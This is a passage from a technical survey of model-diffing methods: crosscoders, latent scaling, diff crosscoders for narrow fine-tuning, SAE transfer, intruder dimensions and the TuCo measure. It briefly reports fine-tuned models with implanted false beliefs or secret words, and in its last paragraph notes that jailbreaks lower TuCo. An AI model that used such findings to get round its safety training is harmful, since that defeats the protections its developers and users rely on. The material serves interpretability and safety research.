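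The standard crosscoder's L1 penalty adds $\lambda f(\|d^{base}\|+\|d^{chat}\|)$ to the loss for each feature with activation $f$. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base, and its activation is 1. With squared error, the best length $d$ for a decoder direction minimises

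$$(s-d)^2+\lambda d,$$

where $s$ is the feature's strength in that model. The solution is $d=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda=0.6$, the chat direction has length 0.7 and the base direction disappears, so $\Delta$ is 1. Without the penalty, $\Delta$ would have been 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder rebuilds one concept with different features in the two models. If a concept has strength 1 in both, the penalty for a single shared feature is $f(1+1)=2f$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same direction have the same total penalty, $f+f=2f$, and rebuild the activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of them, the two features were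 mainly active in different contexts, so the models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base's activations:

$$\beta^{base}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\|\beta f(x)\,d^{chat}-h^{base}(x)\|^2.$$

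The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{chat}$, and the ratio $\nu=\beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ indicates how much the base model shares the feature. For example, a feature with $f=1$ and a direction of length 1 might be active on 100 tokens. If the chat model's activations contain the concept at strength 2 on all 100 tokens, and the base model's contain it at the same strength on only 70, then $\beta^{chat}=2$, $\beta^{base}=1.4$ and $\nu=0.7$, so the feature is clearly not specific to the chat model.

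The check can also identify whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred. After shrinkage, the crosscoder no longer rebuilds the feature in the base, so the feature remains in the reconstruction error. After decoupling, other features rebuild it, so it appears in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues calculate a ratio for each part and call a feature truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

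They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK. Instead of applying the penalty, it keeps the $nk$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ inputs and sets all others to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base direction towards zero. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the $nk$ activations where one would do.

The table compares the two methods for five pairs of models. Here "false" means a ratio above 0.6.

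| Fine-tuned model | Chat-only features with L1 | Of these, false | Chat-only features with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

(For the medical and reasoning models, "chat-only" means found only in the further-trained model. The medical model started from the Gemma chat model, and the reasoning model from one that already had some reasoning training.)

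Between half and nearly all of the apparently new features found with L1 were false. In Gemma, BatchTopK found more features with ratios below 0.4 than the L1 crosscoder did (979 compared with 201). Only 134 BatchTopK features had a $\Delta$ of 0.9 or more, so that threshold seems to leave out many features that are largely specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the chat model's predictions. They added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's normal ones. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ into a higher half and a lower half. Near the start of an answer, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the lower half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, features with a high $\Delta$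 closed no more of the gap than those with a low $\Delta$.

The chat-only features found with BatchTopK include one that responds to false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for requests that the model should refuse. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

Even features that pass latent scaling may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Latent scaling examines the base only on inputs where the feature is active in the crosscoder. Suppose the base uses a certain direction to represent a polite refusal when it reads one in a novel, and the chat model uses the same direction when somebody asks how to build a bomb. The base's activations on the bomb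 request would not contain that direction, so the feature would pass as chat-specific. Latent scaling can therefore correct a search error, but it can't rule out a component that is present but inactive in the base. Steering the base, as Kassem and colleagues do, addresses that possibility more directly.

### Changes that a crosscoder misses

BatchTopK can also err in the other direction because, as Minder and colleagues point out, it favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes precedence over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but decoupling also increased and the number of truly chat-specific features did not increase.

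Kassem and colleagues argue that this preference makes existing crosscoders unsuitable for narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour only on certain subjects. For example, omitting a feature that is active on every tenth token with strength 1 adds 0.1 to the crosscoder's average squared error. Omitting a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 with strength 3 adds only 0.0009, even if that feature controls the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

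Their alternative adds a term for the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta=\left\|(h^{ft}-h^{base})-(D^{ft}-D^{base})\,z_\Delta\right\|^2.$$

The matrices $D^{ft}$ and $D^{base}$ contain the decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the features that the crosscoder doesn't reserve for shared content. Features common to both models therefore can't help explain the difference. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and recorded both models' activations on all the answers. This gave the crosscoder more text where the models differ.

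They tested the method on ten models, each trained to have a specific peculiarity, such as a false belief or a secret word to hint at. For each model, they selected the three features with the most uneven decoder norms, and they report that steering with these features reliably changed the trained behaviour. One model had acquired a preference through subliminal learning from numbers, and one of its strongest features responded to cats together with scores and other numbers.

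The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence that medical or reasoning training created no features. However, in a crosscoder with most of its features set aside for differences, some features will always rank highest by decoder norm, whether or not fine-tuning created anything. The evidence that the selected features matter comes from steering, but successfully steering the fine-tuned model doesn't show that the base lacked the feature.

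*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies a related design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, to models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither model is the base of the other, so a feature that appears in only one of them could date from that model's pretraining rather than its fine-tuning.

### Using the base model's features on the chat model

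A simpler way to look for new features is to train a sparse autoencoder on only the base model and apply it to the chat model. If it reconstructs the chat model's activations well, those activations consist mostly of directions that were already useful for describing the base model.

An autoencoder trained on the base model usually works on the fine-tuned model too. Mistral-7B's chat version has a loss of 1.70 on general text. Replacing the activations of a middle layer with the reconstruction from the chat model's own autoencoder raises the loss to 1.78, while using the base model's autoencoder raises it to 1.80. The difference is also small on the chat model's own answers to instructions, where the loss rises from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat autoencoder and to 0.49 with the base one. Qwen1.5 0.5B gives similar results on general text.

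These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, such as the start-of-text marker. The base model's autoencoder reconstructs those activations poorly. Further training on 5 million tokens solved this for Mistral, making the base autoencoder about as good on the chat model as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

The first version of Gemma 2B is an exception. The autoencoder trained on its base model doesn't work on its chat model, probably because the two models' weights differ far more than those of other such pairs. This kind of failure can occur without many new features in the chat model. If fine-tuning had only rotated the whole activation space, none of the old directions would fit, but each feature would still have an exact counterpart.

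Good transfer doesn't rule out new features either. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a handful of rare features could be missing from the reconstruction with hardly any effect on the loss. Kassem and colleagues found the same weakness in crosscoders.

### Features that emerge, persist or disappear

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a separate autoencoder for each model and looked for matching features. Their base model was a one-layer transformer trained on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua code and another on simple English stories, then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights along a curved path.

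Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. Horn and Elliott counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the next model. They counted a feature with no such match as having disappeared, and a feature in the next model that matched none in the earlier model as having emerged.

Only 959 of the base's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. In the merged model, 1,210 features had a match in at least one of the two fine-tunes. Of these, 481 came from the base and 729 emerged during fine-tuning. One feature that persisted throughout, even in the copy trained on stories, responds to the assignment of a value to a variable. Many of the other persistent features track punctuation or formatting.

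Fine-tuning seems unlikely to have replaced 94% of the base's features, and a case that Horn and Elliott describe suggests another explanation. The base had a feature for the part of a Python program that handles errors. The closest feature in the Lua model had a correlation of only 0.41 with it, so Horn and Elliott counted the original as having disappeared. But the Lua feature also responded to error handling, and was seven times more active on other tokens. Fine-tuning may have broadened the old feature, in which case the correlation threshold led them to count one change as both a disappearance and an emergence.

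The autoencoders could also cause mismatches. Each starts from its own random weights, so some features could have no match even if the model hadn't changed. Horn and Elliott also trained each autoencoder on a different mixture of text to suit its model, which could add to the mismatches.

A researcher can estimate this effect by training two autoencoders with different seeds on the base alone. Let $q$ be the proportion of features that match between them, and let $m$ be the proportion that match between the fine-tuned model and the base. If new features never match and old ones match at the rate $q$, the proportion of truly new features in the fine-tuned model is about

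$$n=1-\frac{m}{q}.$$

For example, if $m$ is 60% and $q$ is 70%, only about 14% of the features are new, not 40%. The same reasoning applies to features that disappear. With a match rate of 6%, seed differences could explain nearly all the disappearances only if $q$ were also close to 6%. If $q$ were 30%, about 80% of the base's features would still have disappeared. A crosscoder avoids comparing two separate lists of features, but a second crosscoder with a different seed might divide the same activations into different features, so a claim that a feature is new should also hold across several crosscoder seeds.

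Horn and Elliott say that features correlate less well between their models than they would between two similar transformers trained with the same settings on identical data. If so, common descent did less to keep features alike in these small models than shared training data would have. The lack of a matching feature is then weak evidence that a model has a separate origin.

### New directions in the weights

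Fine-tuning can also produce something that looks new in the weights themselves. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which each term reads the input along the direction $v_i$ and writes to the output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The directions $u_i$ are all at right angles to one another.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest directions of fine-tuned matrices with all those of the base. They call a direction $y$ an intruder dimension if

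$$\max_i \cos(y,x_i)<\epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the base's directions and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. In other words, an intruder resembles none of the base's singular vectors.

Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, LLaMA2-7B had intruders after LoRA training with ranks up to at least 256, but not after training on mathematics with a rank of 2,048. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. Full fine-tuning thus made small adjustments to the base's main directions, whereas low-rank training added strong ones that matched none of them. The intruders' singular values grew gradually during training, and their directions changed too.

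An intruder can be a combination of the old directions and still count as new, because the definition compares it with each old direction separately. If a matrix has 4,096 orthogonal singular vectors that span its output space, a direction made from equal parts of all of them has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$ with each. The definition therefore identifies a new axis, which need not add a dimension to the space.

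Shuttleworth and colleagues also reduced the singular values of the intruders after training. The models became considerably better at predicting text like their pretraining data, and performance on the new task dropped only slightly. So the parts of the weights that looked newest caused much of the forgetting but mattered less for the new skill. Full fine-tuning teaches new tasks without intruders, so a new ability doesn't require new singular vectors.

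LoRA is a borderline case for the historical criterion. It trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. These have no ancestor in the base, so while they are stored in a separate file, the fine-tuned model clearly has new components. Once the developer adds their product to the original matrix, every weight has an ancestor again. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding, so the count of new components can depend on how the developer saved the model.

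### Subtracting the base layer by layer

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular answer. Their method works as follows.

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and record the state $x_l$ of the residual stream before each layer $l$.
2. Give the same state to the corresponding layer of the base. Its output, $f^{base}_l(x_l)$, is the pre-training component.
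3. Subtract that output from the fine-tuned layer's output to get the fine-tuning component, $FTC_l=f^{ft}_l(x_l)-f^{base}_l(x_l)$.
4. Add up each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt. If the totals are $F$ for fine-tuning and $P$ for pre-training, the tuning contribution is
$$\mathrm{TuCo}=\frac{\|F\|}{\|P\|+\|F\|}.$$

Using the same input for both layers matters because, if each model ran on its own, a late layer's outputs could differ merely because earlier layers had changed. With identical inputs, any difference comes from that layer's weights. The subtraction can help to separate a component that fine-tuning changed from one that only received a new trigger. If an unchanged late layer responds to a signal that the base model's earlier layers never produced, its response belongs to the pre-training component, and the fine-tuning component appears in the earlier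 layer that now produces the signal.

Nuti and colleagues motivate the method by supposing that a fine-tuned model consists of the base's circuits plus some new ones, so the subtraction cancels the old circuits and leaves only the new ones. But they point out that the subtraction works even if this assumption is false, because one can always write a layer's output as the base's output plus a difference. One could do the same with two unrelated models of the same size, so the existence of a fine-tuning component is no evidence that fine-tuning created a circuit.

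The difference leaves some things undetermined, as in this example with a single neuron. Suppose the neuron adds 2 to the residual stream in the base model for a certain input.

| Effect of fine-tuning on the neuron | Its output afterwards | Fine-tuning component | TuCo for this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Strengthens it | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Switches it off | 0 | −2 | 50% |
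| Leaves it alone, but a new neuron adds 2 | 2, plus 2 from the new neuron | 2 | 50% |

Removing an old neuron gives the same score as adding a new one of equal strength. The two cases differ in sign here, but in a real layer the component is a sum over thousands of neurons, and we can't tell from its direction which of them changed.

The fine-tuning component affects behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues increased it by 25% in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with statements of Christian belief rose by 24%. TuCo depends strongly on the input. In eight of the nine models they tested, a random chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time.

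Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, reduced TuCo, and successful jailbreaks usually had lower TuCo than unsuccessful ones. A search for new components that uses only web text or jailbreaks could therefore miss components that are active in ordinary conversation.
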